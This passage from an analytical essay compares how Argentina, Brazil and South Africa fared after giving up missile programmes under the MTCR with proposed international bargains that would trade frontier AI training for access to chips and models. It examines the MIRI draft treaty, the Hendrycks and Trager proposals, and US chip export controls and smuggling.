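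A Russian rocket launched the small photographic satellite uSAT-1 in August 1996. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, twenty engineers built it at the aeronautics institute in Córdoba for $1.1 million, and most of them had worked on the Condor. So at least some of the Condor engineers found civilian space work, though few can have used what they knew about casting large motors.

NASA launched SAC-B, the product of the 1991 agreement, in November 1996. A fault in the launcher ruined the satellite, but the cooperation continued. NASA launched SAC-A in 1998, SAC-C in 2000 and SAC-D, which measured ocean salinity, in 2011. SpaceX's Falcon 9 launched two large radar satellites, SAOCOM 1A and 1B, in 2018 and 2020.

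The launches have continued under Javier Milei, who became president in December 2023. In a 2025 statement published by the United Nations Office for Outer Space Affairs, Argentina reported that NASA would carry its small satellite ATENEA on Artemis II, a crewed flight round the Moon. ATENEA had completed its mission by April 2026, according to *Orbita*, the newsletter of VENG, the state company that helped build the satellite. SpaceX then launched a National University of La Plata satellite, as Rodriguez reported in October in *Así fue el exitoso lanzamiento del primer nanosatélite universitario argentino* (2026). A larger ocean-observing satellite, SABIA-Mar, had been built but was still waiting for a launch when Gutiérrez described it in *Argentina acaba de terminar de fabricar poderoso satélite*.

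In 1991 Guido Di Tella's chief of staff recommended relying on foreign launches. Blinder (2015), in *Hacia una política espacial en la Argentina*, writes that the end of the Condor, together with other policies, won Argentina the "confidence" of the great powers. The early NASA missions are good evidence of that confidence, because NASA chose its partners. The SpaceX flights are much weaker evidence, because SpaceX sells launches to customers from dozens of countries that never had a missile to give up.

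### The quarrel of 1997

In late October 1997, as Brazil prepared the first flight of its VLS launcher, Raúl Alfonsín attacked Carlos Menem for having cancelled the Condor. He called it a "useless, anti-Argentine, and unnecessary gesture" to satisfy the United States. Andrés Cisneros, by then deputy foreign minister, answered that the Condor had been a clandestine operation, begun under the military government and continued by Alfonsín without any international safeguards. Brazil had its own launcher, he said, because it "did things correctly" and in accordance with the MTCR. (The Nuclear Threat Initiative dates the exchange to 31 November, a day that does not exist. The newspaper report it cites is from 31 October.)

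Cisneros was right about the secrecy, since Alfonsín had approved the missile's exports and its state-backed company in secret decrees. But his account of Brazil was much too favorable, because two Brazilian companies had tried to turn the same family of rockets into missiles, and the launcher's manager had publicly admitted buying parts on the black market.

Alfonsín's comparison was not much better, because Brazil had kept a launcher under construction, whereas the Condor was an unfinished missile. Both men also spoke before the VLS had flown. It took off on 2 November, two days after the newspaper report, and failed about a minute into the flight.

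### A launcher plan and a private promise

Argentina already wanted a launcher by then. Its revised space plan of 1997 made access to space a main objective, and in March of that year the head of CONAE, Conrado Varotto, proposed building a rocket with Brazil that could lift 1,000 kg to 1,000 km. In December 1998 he and Cisneros announced a national project, the New Generation Space Vehicle, which was to conform to the MTCR guidelines and fly in 2003. Varotto expected the project to need $60–70 million of public money over four years, and he expected private investors to supply most of the rest.

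The public documents on Argentina's admission contain no promise to forgo a space launcher, but Argentina had made one in private. *Argentine Plans to Develop a Space Launch Vehicle*, a confidential US embassy cable from September 2007 reproduced by Scoop, refers to a "series of assurances since 1992" that Argentina had no plans to develop one. When an American diplomat raised these assurances, Varotto became agitated but did not deny them. He said that Di Tella had promised to forgo a launcher only "for the foreseeable future", and that this could cover five to seven years at most. When the diplomat pointed out that Argentina had reaffirmed the commitment in 2000, Varotto replied that his government had argued even then that it needed a launcher.

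Varotto also said that in 1994 he had shown the embassy's science adviser a draft of the space plan that openly included a launcher, and that the adviser had checked with Washington and found no objection. Varotto is the cable's only source for this, but his account fits *Clarín*'s 1998 report that the United States had approved the project. Different American offices may have given different answers, or the US government may have changed its position.

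Judging by the cable, Argentina's terms were closer to South Africa's than the published record suggests. But South Africa signed a document setting out the steps for ending its launcher programme, while the wording Varotto remembered had no end date. Fifteen years later, he could therefore still maintain that Argentina had kept its promise when the embassy claimed otherwise.

Varotto's reasons for wanting a launcher also show what membership had brought. He called cooperation with NASA "excellent". But the launch companies acceptable to Washington were expensive, and Argentina did not want to use cheaper Chinese or Indian rockets in breach of American export rules, which can apply to a satellite because it contains American parts. As a junior partner, Argentina also could not be sure of getting its own instruments into space. Varotto offered to let the United States monitor the launcher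 project, and said he would stop it "immediately" if the Americans solved Argentina's launch problem.

The embassy wanted to take up his offer of talks. It advised against complaining in public, because an election was near and the issue could help a nationalist government.

Lack of money delayed the launcher more than American disapproval did. La Nación's 2007 article *Probaron en secreto un cohete argentino* reports that the work had not gone beyond theoretical calculations. In 2003, little more than a year after Argentina defaulted on its debt, the Economy Ministry cancelled the launcher and the conversion of Falda del Carmen to prioritize satellites. Argentina chaired the MTCR that year.

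### Tronador and the return to Falda del Carmen

The government revived the project in 2007 under the name Tronador ("thunderer"). The first rocket was less than four metres long, weighed about 60 kg and had no guidance. It took off from a site near Bahía Blanca on the second attempt, in June or July, depending on the account.

The launcher project had modest resources. An April 2007 decree allowed state scientists to work on it as volunteers, outside their normal hours, in return for a share of the future profits of VENG, the company named after the 1998 project. VENG's running costs that year were 900,000 pesos, about $300,000.

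VENG went back to the bunkers at Falda del Carmen that Domingo Cavallo had wanted to blow up. CONAE said that Tronador had started from scratch, but in 2008 researchers told the newspaper *Perfil* that Condor engineers were working on it and that some had returned from the United States for the job. Both statements may be true. Tronador's liquid-fuel engines owed little to the Condor's solid-fuel motors, but experience of building and testing large rockets is useful with either fuel. Argentina had declined to give the Americans the names of people who had worked on the Condor, and some of those people were available to work on a new rocket some fifteen years later.

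The MTCR sets no limit on a member's own rockets, although *La Nación* reported that the planned Tronador II was just within international limits. If the MTCR did set a limit of 500 kg carried 300 km, Tronador II would exceed it. The version planned in 2007 was to put more than 200 kg into orbit, and a rocket that powerful could carry 500 kg far beyond 300 km.

Even the test rockets in the current plan come close to the regime's range threshold. A rocket fired straight up at speed $v$ climbs to a height of $v^2/2g$, and the same rocket fired at the best angle travels $v^2/g$ over the ground, so its range is about twice its greatest height, ignoring air resistance and the Earth's curvature. The smallest of the three planned rockets, the Tronador II-70, is meant to reach an altitude of 150 km, which implies a range of about 300 km. The II-150 is meant to reach 400 km, which implies a range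 of about 800 km. The third, the II-250, is the launcher itself.

Tronador would nevertheless make a worse weapon than the Condor II. VENG's *Presupuesto 2025*, the company's official plan for that year, specifies kerosene and liquid oxygen for both stages. Liquid oxygen boils away, so a crew could not keep the rocket fuelled and ready.

The larger test rockets mostly failed. In February 2014 the first rose about two metres, caught on its launch pad and fell over. A second climbed to 2.2 km that August. In April 2017 the engine of a two-stage rocket stopped after eight seconds, and the rocket fell back and exploded. CONAE then ended the series. These were engineering failures, but a lack of money probably contributed, because a team that can afford a flight only every two or three years learns slowly.

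CONAE approved a new plan in May 2022. MundoGEO's *Tronador II launcher surpasses a new technological milestone* (2024) reports that VENG made the thrust chamber of the launcher's main engine at Falda del Carmen, partly by 3D printing. The finished launcher is supposed to put 500 kg into a 600 km orbit.

### Is Tronador still alive?

Milei's government cut state spending on science and technology by 32.9 per cent in 2024, the largest fall since records began in 1972, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Milei's chainsaw slashes funds for Argentina's science and research institutes* (2025). In its 2025 plan, VENG still listed work on all three rockets but expected no significant investment. The smallest, the II-70, was only at the preliminary design stage. VENG expected its contracts with CONAE to bring in about 18 billion pesos (then some $18 million), which also had to cover satellite operations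 and ground stations.

Union officials at VENG said several workers had received dismissal telegrams, according to El Cronista's *Alertan por despidos y recorte en la empresa clave para la industria*. Opposition deputies demanded an explanation in the Cámara de Diputados de la Nación's *Proyecto de Resolución* (2026) on VENG. They write that press counts of the technicians dismissed in May 2025 ranged from 16 to 30, and they cite the union's claim that almost everyone who worked on Tronador's propulsion had resigned. VENG denies that the departures affected any current project.

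A second draft, the Cámara de Diputados de la Nación's *Proyecto de Resolución* (2026) on CONAE, says the government has dismantled Tronador in practice. It puts the agency's budget at 70 billion pesos in 2025 and 42 billion in 2026, before a further cut of 4.4 billion. The deputies call this a fall of more than 53 per cent, but by their own figures it is 46 per cent. Inflation would make the real fall larger, though they do not say whether they allowed for it.

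The deputies and the union have reasons to describe the damage as severe, and VENG has reasons to play it down. VENG's budget supports the critics on the main point, because the company plans no significant investment and so is unlikely to finish a 27-metre launcher soon. El Heraldo's *Una empresa del Estado argentino promete lanzar cohetes al espacio en 2029* reports that VENG has promised launches in 2029, and another published date is 2030. In 2008 the project's manager expected Tronador II to fly in 2010.

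Argentines were still arguing about the cost of the Tronador project in September 2026, after Noel de Castro, an Argentine astronaut candidate, questioned the spending. Héctor Luis Carletti defended the project in Perfil's *El Proyecto Tronador exige más que una mirada contable* (2026), which is reproduced in Abel's *El Proyecto espacial Tronador, una asignatura pendiente de Argentina* (2026). The essay argues that Argentina has to master technologies "that no country transfers" and that non-proliferation rules protect. Argentina had no test stands for liquid-fuel engines and no suppliers with aerospace certificates, so it had to create both. SpaceX could rent an existing test site and draw on decades of American public investment.

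Carletti is right that these rules made the work slower and more expensive, since a country that cannot buy an engine has to develop one. But he names no particular refusal, and the documented setbacks are failed tests and a lack of funds. Low launch prices have also weakened Varotto's old argument that a national rocket would be the cheapest option. Even the Argentine army was preparing a small satellite for a SpaceX rocket in August 2026, according to Infobae's *Es el kilómetro cero* (2026).

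### Three accidents in Brazil

On the VLS's first flight, in November 1997, one of the four motors around its base did not ignite. The rocket veered off course, and controllers destroyed it. On the second flight, in December 1999, the second stage failed, and controllers again destroyed the rocket. On 22 August 2003, three days before the planned third launch, one of the motors ignited on the pad at Alcântara while technicians were working around it. The fire killed 21 people and destroyed the launch tower.

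The embargo on Brazil affected guidance most, but all three accidents began in the solid-fuel motors or their ignition, which Brazil had been developing since the Sonda rockets. Export controls therefore cannot have caused the accidents directly, though they may have contributed by delaying the programme and using up money that could have paid for more tests. The Brazilian inquiry into the 2003 accident found that an electrical fault had probably set off the igniter, and also criticised years of inadequate funding, staffing and safety management.

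Russian specialists helped Brazil revise the design, but the VLS never flew again, and Brazil formally gave it up in 2016. Brazil is developing a smaller rocket, the VLM, with the German space agency as its intended successor. Engineers first fired the VLM's main motor on the ground in October 2021. The motor holds about 12 tonnes of propellant, about 27 times the amount that puts a motor in the MTCR's Category I, so Germany, a member of the regime, was willing to cooperate on equipment in the most sensitive category. The VLM had still not flown by the end of 2025.

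Brazil did better with sounding rockets and satellites. European researchers have used its VSB-30 rocket since 2005. Chinese rockets launched the Earth-observation satellites that Brazil built with China, and in 2021 an Indian rocket launched Amazonia-1, the first such satellite Brazil designed by itself.

### Renting out Alcântara

Alcântara lies just south of the equator, where the Earth's rotation gives a rocket heading east almost the largest possible push. Foreign companies were interested in the site, but most satellites contain American parts, and the US government would not let those satellites go there without an agreement to protect American technology.

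Fernando Henrique Cardoso's government signed a technology safeguards agreement with the United States in April 2000. It gave Americans control over access to their equipment and forbade Brazil to spend its launch income on developing rockets. Many members of the Brazilian Congress considered these terms an insult to national sovereignty, and the agreement never came into force.

Brazil turned to Ukraine, which had joined the MTCR in 1998, and in 2003 the two countries agreed to launch Ukrainian Cyclone-4 rockets from Alcântara. According to a State Department cable of January 2009, later leaked, the United States did not object as long as Ukraine transferred no rocket technology to Brazil, which had been admitted to the MTCR more than thirteen years earlier. The venture had launched no rockets when Brazil withdrew in 2015.

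Brazil and the United States signed a new technology safeguards agreement in March 2019, which came into force that December. Brazil may now spend launch income on its space programme, but still not on Category I systems, a class that includes satellite launchers. The agreement lets Brazil earn money by hosting launches of other countries' rockets, but denies it access to the technology in them.

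Brazil has so far earned little rent from its Alcântara launch site. In March 2023 the South Korean company Innospace flew a suborbital test rocket from there with a Brazilian navigation system on board. In December 2025 it attempted the site's first orbital launch since the VLS, but the rocket failed soon after lift-off.

### South Africa after the RSA-3

South Africa has not tried to replace the RSA-3 with a rocket of similar size. NASA launched SunSat, built at Stellenbosch University, in 1999. A Russian rocket launched the government's SumbandilaSat in 2009, and a Falcon 9 carried three small ship-tracking satellites in 2022. The country set up a national space agency in 2010. The Overberg range has stayed open, mainly for testing shorter-range weapons, and foreign armed forces pay to use it.

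South Africa's nearest equivalent to a launcher programme is a project at the University of KwaZulu-Natal. Its students and engineers have built small rockets that burn solid fuel with a liquid oxidiser, and one launched from Overberg in March 2021 reached almost 18 km. A rocket launched from the same range in July 1989 had flown 1,450 km. The university group has also been developing a liquid-fuel engine for a possible small launcher.

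Of the three countries, South Africa is the clearest case of outside pressure ending a launcher, because the demolition removed the machines that made its large motors. Even without that pressure, the country might not have had a working launch industry, since the RSA-3's managers had found almost no customers before the programme ended and later governments had more urgent uses for the money.

### What members can now buy

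Membership does not entitle a state to launch technology, and suppliers have both refused and helped members. The United States was unhappy about Argentina's launcher in 2007 and opposed Ukrainian transfers to Brazil in 2009, while Germany and Russia worked with Brazil on its rockets. Each supplier made its own decisions under the regime, so a new member's prospects depended on its relations with particular governments.

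American policy has since become more permissive. Under the 1993 policy, the United States would not encourage new launcher programmes, even among members of the regime. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued guidance that lets officials consider, case by case, exports of some Category I items, including space launch systems, to partners with good non-proliferation records. In September 2025 the Trump administration decided to treat large drones more like aircraft in export decisions, which helps drone makers but not launcher programmes.

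The new guidance allows sales but does not guarantee them, so relations with Washington may matter more than membership in the regime. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, is one of Donald Trump's closest allies abroad. Trump stopped aid to South Africa in February 2025 and imposed heavy tariffs on Brazil that summer. Argentina is therefore probably the best placed of the three to ask for American launch technology, but its government has been cutting the budget that would pay for it.

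### Missile work since admission

There is no good evidence that any of the three countries has resumed work on a long-range ballistic missile. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's chronology calls Tronador I a "ballistic missile", but the label hardly suits an unguided research rocket with a payload of a few kilograms. In 2007 senior Argentine officers told *La Nación* that they preferred to stay out of the project, and the Defence Ministry did not want to be involved either. The missile that Argentina's armed forces were upgrading in 2008, the Aspide, was an anti-aircraft weapon with an original range of 13 km.

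Of the three countries, Brazil has come closest to the MTCR's thresholds. Avibras, the company that had planned the SS missiles, has been developing a cruise missile for the Brazilian army with a stated range of 300 km, the range at which the MTCR's controls on complete missiles begin. Its warhead of about 200 kg keeps it out of Category I. A cruise missile flies on wings under power, so this is not a return to the SS series. Avibras sought protection from its creditors again in 2022, which slowed the work.

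## Proposals to exchange frontier AI development for civilian AI access

Governments negotiated the missile bargains and largely carried them out, but the AI bargains are only proposals. As far as the public record shows, no government had accepted one by December 2026. The proposals differ widely in what a state would have to give up. Some would require it to stop training frontier models, some would let it train them under licence, and some would give it access without requiring anything in return.

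Three papers set out terms in enough detail to compare. The closest to a straight exchange is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit. It would ban large training runs worldwide and leave existing models in use. MIRI fears that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task, would wipe out humanity if developers built it with anything like today's methods. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) relies on threats between great powers instead of a ban. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) would tie trade in AI to a state's safety rules.

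| | Scher and colleagues | Hendrycks and colleagues | Trager and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a state would stop | Large training runs, and research that makes training more efficient | Bids for dominance through AI, for fear of sabotage | Unlicensed frontier training |
| What it could go on doing | Running existing models, small training runs, specialised AI | Using AI in its economy and armed forces | Frontier training under licence |
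| What it would receive | Permission to buy and run AI chips | Nothing specified | Trade in AI chips and products |
| Its vote | None, unless it joins the United States and China on the council | None | Possible representation on the board |
| Who would check | American and Chinese inspectors, a joint technical body, intelligence agencies | Mainly rivals' intelligence agencies | National regulators, audited by an international body |
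| What would follow a breach | Sanctions, loss of chips and, as a last resort, attack | Sabotage, up to attacks on data centres | Loss of certification, and with it trade |

### Training, exporting and using

A promise not to train frontier models restricts a state's domestic development, but the state can still buy chips, run models and sell AI products. Argentina made a similar promise about the Condor II missile in decree 995. If a state promises only not to export AI technology, its own developers can carry on as before. The MTCR's guidelines cover only members' exports.

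Permission to use a model depends on the continuing consent of the company that trained it, and that company's government may overrule the company. Most customers reach a model through an API, an online connection to the supplier's computers, and the supplier can refuse any new request. A customer with a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model on its own machines for as long as they work. It can also retrain the copy or pass it on, so a supplier that hands over weights gives up most of its control.

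Export law does not yet fit either arrangement well. According to SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, it is open to interpretation how far multilateral export-control standards apply to AI models, training data and algorithms. Just Security, an American law and policy journal, points out that a foreign user could try to get controlled information, such as code for a missile's guidance system, from a public model without having its weights. Some missile technology could therefore leak through a chatbot even if a state refused to export it.

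Trager and colleagues note that running a model takes much less computing power than training it, which makes an exchange possible in principle. A state could give up large training runs and keep many of the everyday benefits of AI, provided someone had already trained a good enough model and would let others use it.

### The MIRI draft treaty

Scher and colleagues measure a training run by the total floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic, it uses. Their draft bans runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP, and further training of older models above $10^{23}$. Between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$, a developer may use only methods on an approved list and needs written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Runs below $10^{22}$ need no permission.

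Developers had already passed the draft's main limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP when MIRI published it in November 2025. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, and at least 50 models had exceeded the limit by mid-2025. Some states would therefore give up a capability they already have. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which required the United States and other naval powers to scrap existing warships.

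The ban also covers research on more efficient training methods and better AI chips. Scher and colleagues dislike this but think it unavoidable, because the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year. After four years at that rate, a training run just under the limit could produce a model as capable as one that would have taken $8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP with the methods used at the start.

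Civilian use would continue under supervision. Companies could keep offering existing chatbots and could develop specialised systems, for example to diagnose disease or drive cars. The treaty's technical body could let such projects exceed the training limit. Owners would keep their chips, but they would have to house any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach $10^{22}$ FLOP and two years to reach $10^{24}$, so a small undeclared cluster could not easily break the ban.

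In return, a member could normally buy AI chips from other members. Sellers would normally have to refuse outsiders. The rule would be stricter for chipmaking machines, as the MTCR's is for missile factories. A member could buy these machines only if the United States and China both agreed, because a country might otherwise join, build a chip industry and leave.

The draft would let a member use a model that someone else had trained only if the owner agreed, and it guarantees no particular amount of computing power. A country without a strong AI industry would mostly get permission to run whatever it could buy or download. That permission still has value, because developers have published the weights of many powerful models and cannot recall them.

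Inspectors would use cameras, power measurements and declarations of what each cluster was doing. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster links between chips than running a model does, so the technical body could also require connections slow enough to make large training runs impractical. If someone suspected a hidden site, the host would have to admit a team within 24 hours of a decision by the treaty's Executive Council. But the council would at first consist only of the United States and China and would have to agree unanimously, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory.

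A breach could lead to closer monitoring, confiscation of hardware or sanctions. As a last resort, any member could sabotage or attack the facilities involved, and the others would agree not to retaliate if the attack was necessary and proportionate. Countries outside the agreement would face the same threat. A member that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making machines.

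Separating training from use may be harder than the draft assumes. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that existing models could bring superintelligence much closer by doing research themselves. They warned that if developers trained models that could do so before a treaty came into force, inspectors would have to control how people used them as well. Models have improved much since then, so a treaty signed now might have to restrict some uses that the draft allows.

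### Threats instead of a treaty

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. His co-authors were Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. All three reject a moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid, and because each side would assume the other was cheating if neither could check.

*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that the great powers will restrain one another through what it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that tried to gain lasting dominance through AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They might begin by spying and secretly spoiling training runs, then move on to cyberattacks on data centres and, in the extreme, to missiles. No state would have to promise anything, though a state might still open its data centres to inspection to show that they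 only served customers and were not worth attacking.

Hendrycks and colleagues would offer nothing to smaller hostile states or terrorist groups. They want to keep AI chips from both, as governments do with enriched uranium. Their measures include export licences, more inspectors and chips that report their location. They come closest to an exchange in their conclusion, where they imagine the powers slowly developing superintelligence under joint supervision with "negotiated benefit-sharing", but they do not say which benefits each party would get.

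MIRI's draft also depends on the threat of attack, but under it a government would know in advance which training runs could bring one. Under mutual sabotage, a government would have to guess what its rivals found intolerable, although Hendrycks and colleagues want the powers to make their thresholds clear.

### Licences and trade

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify states, as the UN's aviation agency audits national air-safety authorities. A certified state would license AI companies, large data centres, and frontier models above a threshold, which they suggest setting at $10^{24}$ FLOP. The MIRI draft, written two years later, would ban training altogether at the same threshold. The plan leaves out military and intelligence systems because, they argue, progress on those would be slower.

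Certified states would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to sell those states chips and models. The organisation might require each member to write these refusals into its own law. The penalties would then apply automatically unless a government intervened, whereas sanctions normally require governments to agree to act.

National regulators would inspect the companies, because leading states would not want foreign inspectors to learn their firms' secrets. The MIRI draft would require much more disclosure, since developers would have to show the technical body all the code and data for any monitored training run. Scher and colleagues admit that sensitive information could leak.

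The 2023 plan is an early form of the exchange because a state would accept limits on AI and get access to chips and markets. But the state would give up only unlicensed development, and Trager and colleagues expect that certification would be required to buy chips but would not guarantee the right to buy them.

### Plans for sharing AI

Other authors have focused on what states would receive. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that many international agreements are in effect deals, and gives the example of the Nagoya Protocol, which can crudely be seen as payment for genetic resources. It also describes a jointly funded centre for frontier models, patterned on the European physics laboratory CERN, that could give businesses in participating countries API access. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) had proposed a similar body, a Frontier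 AI Collaborative, to give states access to advanced AI.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes combining international inspection and a non-proliferation treaty with a frontier project led by the United States and its allies. Members would use the project's models through an API or receive copies. A country that joined instead of building its own models would be making a similar exchange of development for access. The project would still develop frontier AI, so the arrangement would concentrate development rather than end it.

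The most recent plan, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026), gives priority to sharing. It recommends controlled transfers of computing power, algorithms and data to developing countries, along with development funds run through the UN and the World Bank. It lists monitoring of frontier models as a separate measure. The stated purpose of the transfers is to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, not to compensate anyone for stopping frontier AI development.

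### What governments have done

China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. According to the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, the proposal covers international cooperation, technology sharing and governance. The institute is hostile to the idea, which it sees as a way for Beijing to set the rules. Its account does not mention any offer by China to stop training frontier models, or any demand that others stop.

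The United States has moved towards controlling access to frontier models. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the American company Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an article from the British defence institute RUSI. Anthropic had no way to limit access to Americans, so it shut both models down worldwide. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) describes the order as the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models. Rasser (2026) recounts in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that public access to Fable 5 returned after 18 days.

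Neither government was offering access in return for a promise not to train frontier AI. Scher and colleagues conceded in 2025 that the political will for their treaty did not exist, because the United States and China were not worried enough about superintelligence. They suggested starting with smaller steps, such as a joint declaration on responsible AI and a pledge not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

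### Dependence on a few suppliers

A state that gave up training would depend on whoever still had good models or made the chips to run them. The June 2026 shutdown makes this objection hard to dismiss. It was short, and no treaty protected the users, but the order made no exception for friendly countries. Foreign customers could have switched to another American company, subject to the same government, or to a Chinese one.

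Scher and colleagues do not list dependence among the objections they answer, but their draft would reduce it in one respect. The leading countries would also have to stop developing frontier AI, so a state running an older, freely published model would not fall further behind each year. That state would also be much harder to cut off than one that relied on an API.

Dependence on chips would get worse, however. AI chips are typically useful for only a few years, and under the draft the United States and China could each veto a sale of chip-making machines. Inspectors might also fit chips with switches that let the council turn them off remotely if it could not verify how their owner was using them. A country that owned its models and data centres could therefore still depend on the United States and China to keep them running.

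Hendrycks and colleagues discuss dependence, but mainly the West's dependence on Taiwan, which makes most advanced AI chips. They propose that countries subsidize chip factories at home. Few countries could afford this, and the MIRI draft restricts this kind of investment for fear that a country with its own factories would later leave the treaty.

Trager and colleagues offer more to countries that could not build much themselves. The organisation they propose could monitor firms for states that lack the experts to do it, which would make certification cheaper. It or a separate body would also promote the sharing of safe AI technology. These measures would help a poor country qualify for trade, but they would not oblige any company to keep serving that country.

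### Who decides

The best-known bargain of this kind is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its non-nuclear members renounce nuclear weapons, and in return the nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament and share peaceful technology under inspection. The obvious complaint is that the nuclear powers still have their weapons. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites earlier work by Klein and Patrick on the treaty as a model for AI.

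MIRI's draft treaty imposes fairer duties than this, since its training ban would also bind the United States and China, but its procedures are less fair. Those two countries could agree between themselves to amend the treaty for everyone, while other members could only recommend changes and attend a review conference every three years. Military and intelligence data centres might also get lighter inspections, which Scher and colleagues admit could look unfair.

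They reply that the council reflects which countries lead in AI, that a small council can change the rules quickly, and that other powerful states could negotiate a seat. More fundamentally, they argue that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, so even a country with no vote would be safer. A government that shares this fear has a good reason to join, while others would be joining for the chips or to avoid sanctions and attack.

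Trager and colleagues want both leading and less advanced states on their proposed board. They also suggest reserving places for the countries most advanced in AI, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear technology. Without places on the board, leading states might not join, and other states would resent having no influence over a technology that affects them. Under this compromise, smaller countries would have some influence, but less than the leading states.

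### The missile regime in writing on AI

Writers on AI agreements mostly take their precedents from nuclear and chemical weapons control. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft moratorium published two years before MIRI's, took principles from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the same two treaties as the strongest precedents for binding rules. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) draws lessons from five security agreements, including the work of the IAEA. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a survey of the field, adds civil aviation, climate science and CERN as models.

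Trager and colleagues mention the MTCR in a footnote of their paper, alongside three other export-control regimes. They recommend borrowing some of these regimes' methods for AI, such as sharing information about sensitive exports and agreeing not to sell what another member has refused to sell. They treat the MTCR as a group of exporters and do not discuss what countries gave up to join.

Scher and colleagues cite American and Soviet missile treaties as precedents for inspection, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group as a precedent for export controls on chips, but in that discussion they do not mention the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), the group's missile counterpart. None of the main AI proposals appears to use the Condor II, or the terms on which South Africa and Brazil joined the MTCR, as a model. A less prominent article may have done so, but the comparison is not familiar.

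## How far the missile cases apply to frontier AI

The comparisons that follow are inferences from the missile histories and recent work on AI, except where a named author draws the parallel. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, for example, lists the MTCR in a footnote among several commitments analogous to American export controls on AI chips.

### Withholding the chips

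Argentina could not make a guidance system for the Condor II, and the project stalled when its European suppliers stopped helping. An AI developer's nearest equivalent to the guidance system is the advanced chip.

Chips are in one way easier to withhold than missile technology. Some twenty firms and more than 150 Western European engineers contributed to the Condor II, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, so Washington had to press several governments and many companies. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce AI agreements, points out that the chip industry has far fewer critical suppliers. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret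 factory for frontier AI chips today.

China has struggled to replace foreign chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, expects China's Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as America's Nvidia in 2026. The main constraint is a shortage of fast memory. If Huawei used only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

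Smugglers have made up part of the difference. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 they had brought China computing power equal to 660,000 Nvidia H100s, about a third of the country's total. The 90 per cent range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. In the largest case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a front company that sent them on to China. Trade statistics also suggest smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

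A smuggled chip is also more useful to its buyer than a smuggled missile part. Brazil's engineers bought guidance parts on the black market and still could not make them work together, whereas an AI chip works in any suitable server. But a frontier training run needs many thousands of chips, while a missile needs one guidance set, so AI smugglers have more chances of getting caught.

A developer can also rent chips abroad without importing any. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department's export-control office, BIS (2026), issued a rule to stop companies from using remote access to get round the restrictions on shipments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies based in China or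 other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. At full speed, that many could pass the $10^{24}$-operation training limit in MIRI's draft treaty in about a fortnight. The rule will slow Chinese companies that train large models abroad, but it would not enforce a treaty with a limit that low.

American policy has also moved in the other direction. In December 2025, President Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China. According to the IFP think-tank study *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), the January rule that followed could permit exports of up to a million chips. An H200 does about as many calculations per second as an H100, so legal sales could give China more computing power than smugglers had brought in, by Epoch AI's central estimate. The MTCR's members also wavered, but none of them stood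 to earn billions of dollars by helping Argentina finish its missile.

A middle power, a country with considerable resources but far less influence than the United States or China, would be easier to cut off from chips than China. It would have no equivalent of Huawei, and its smaller market would attract fewer smugglers. But export controls affect only what a country has yet to buy. Argentina never had a working guidance system, whereas a state with a frontier AI project already has chips that will work for several years.

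### A project that investors want

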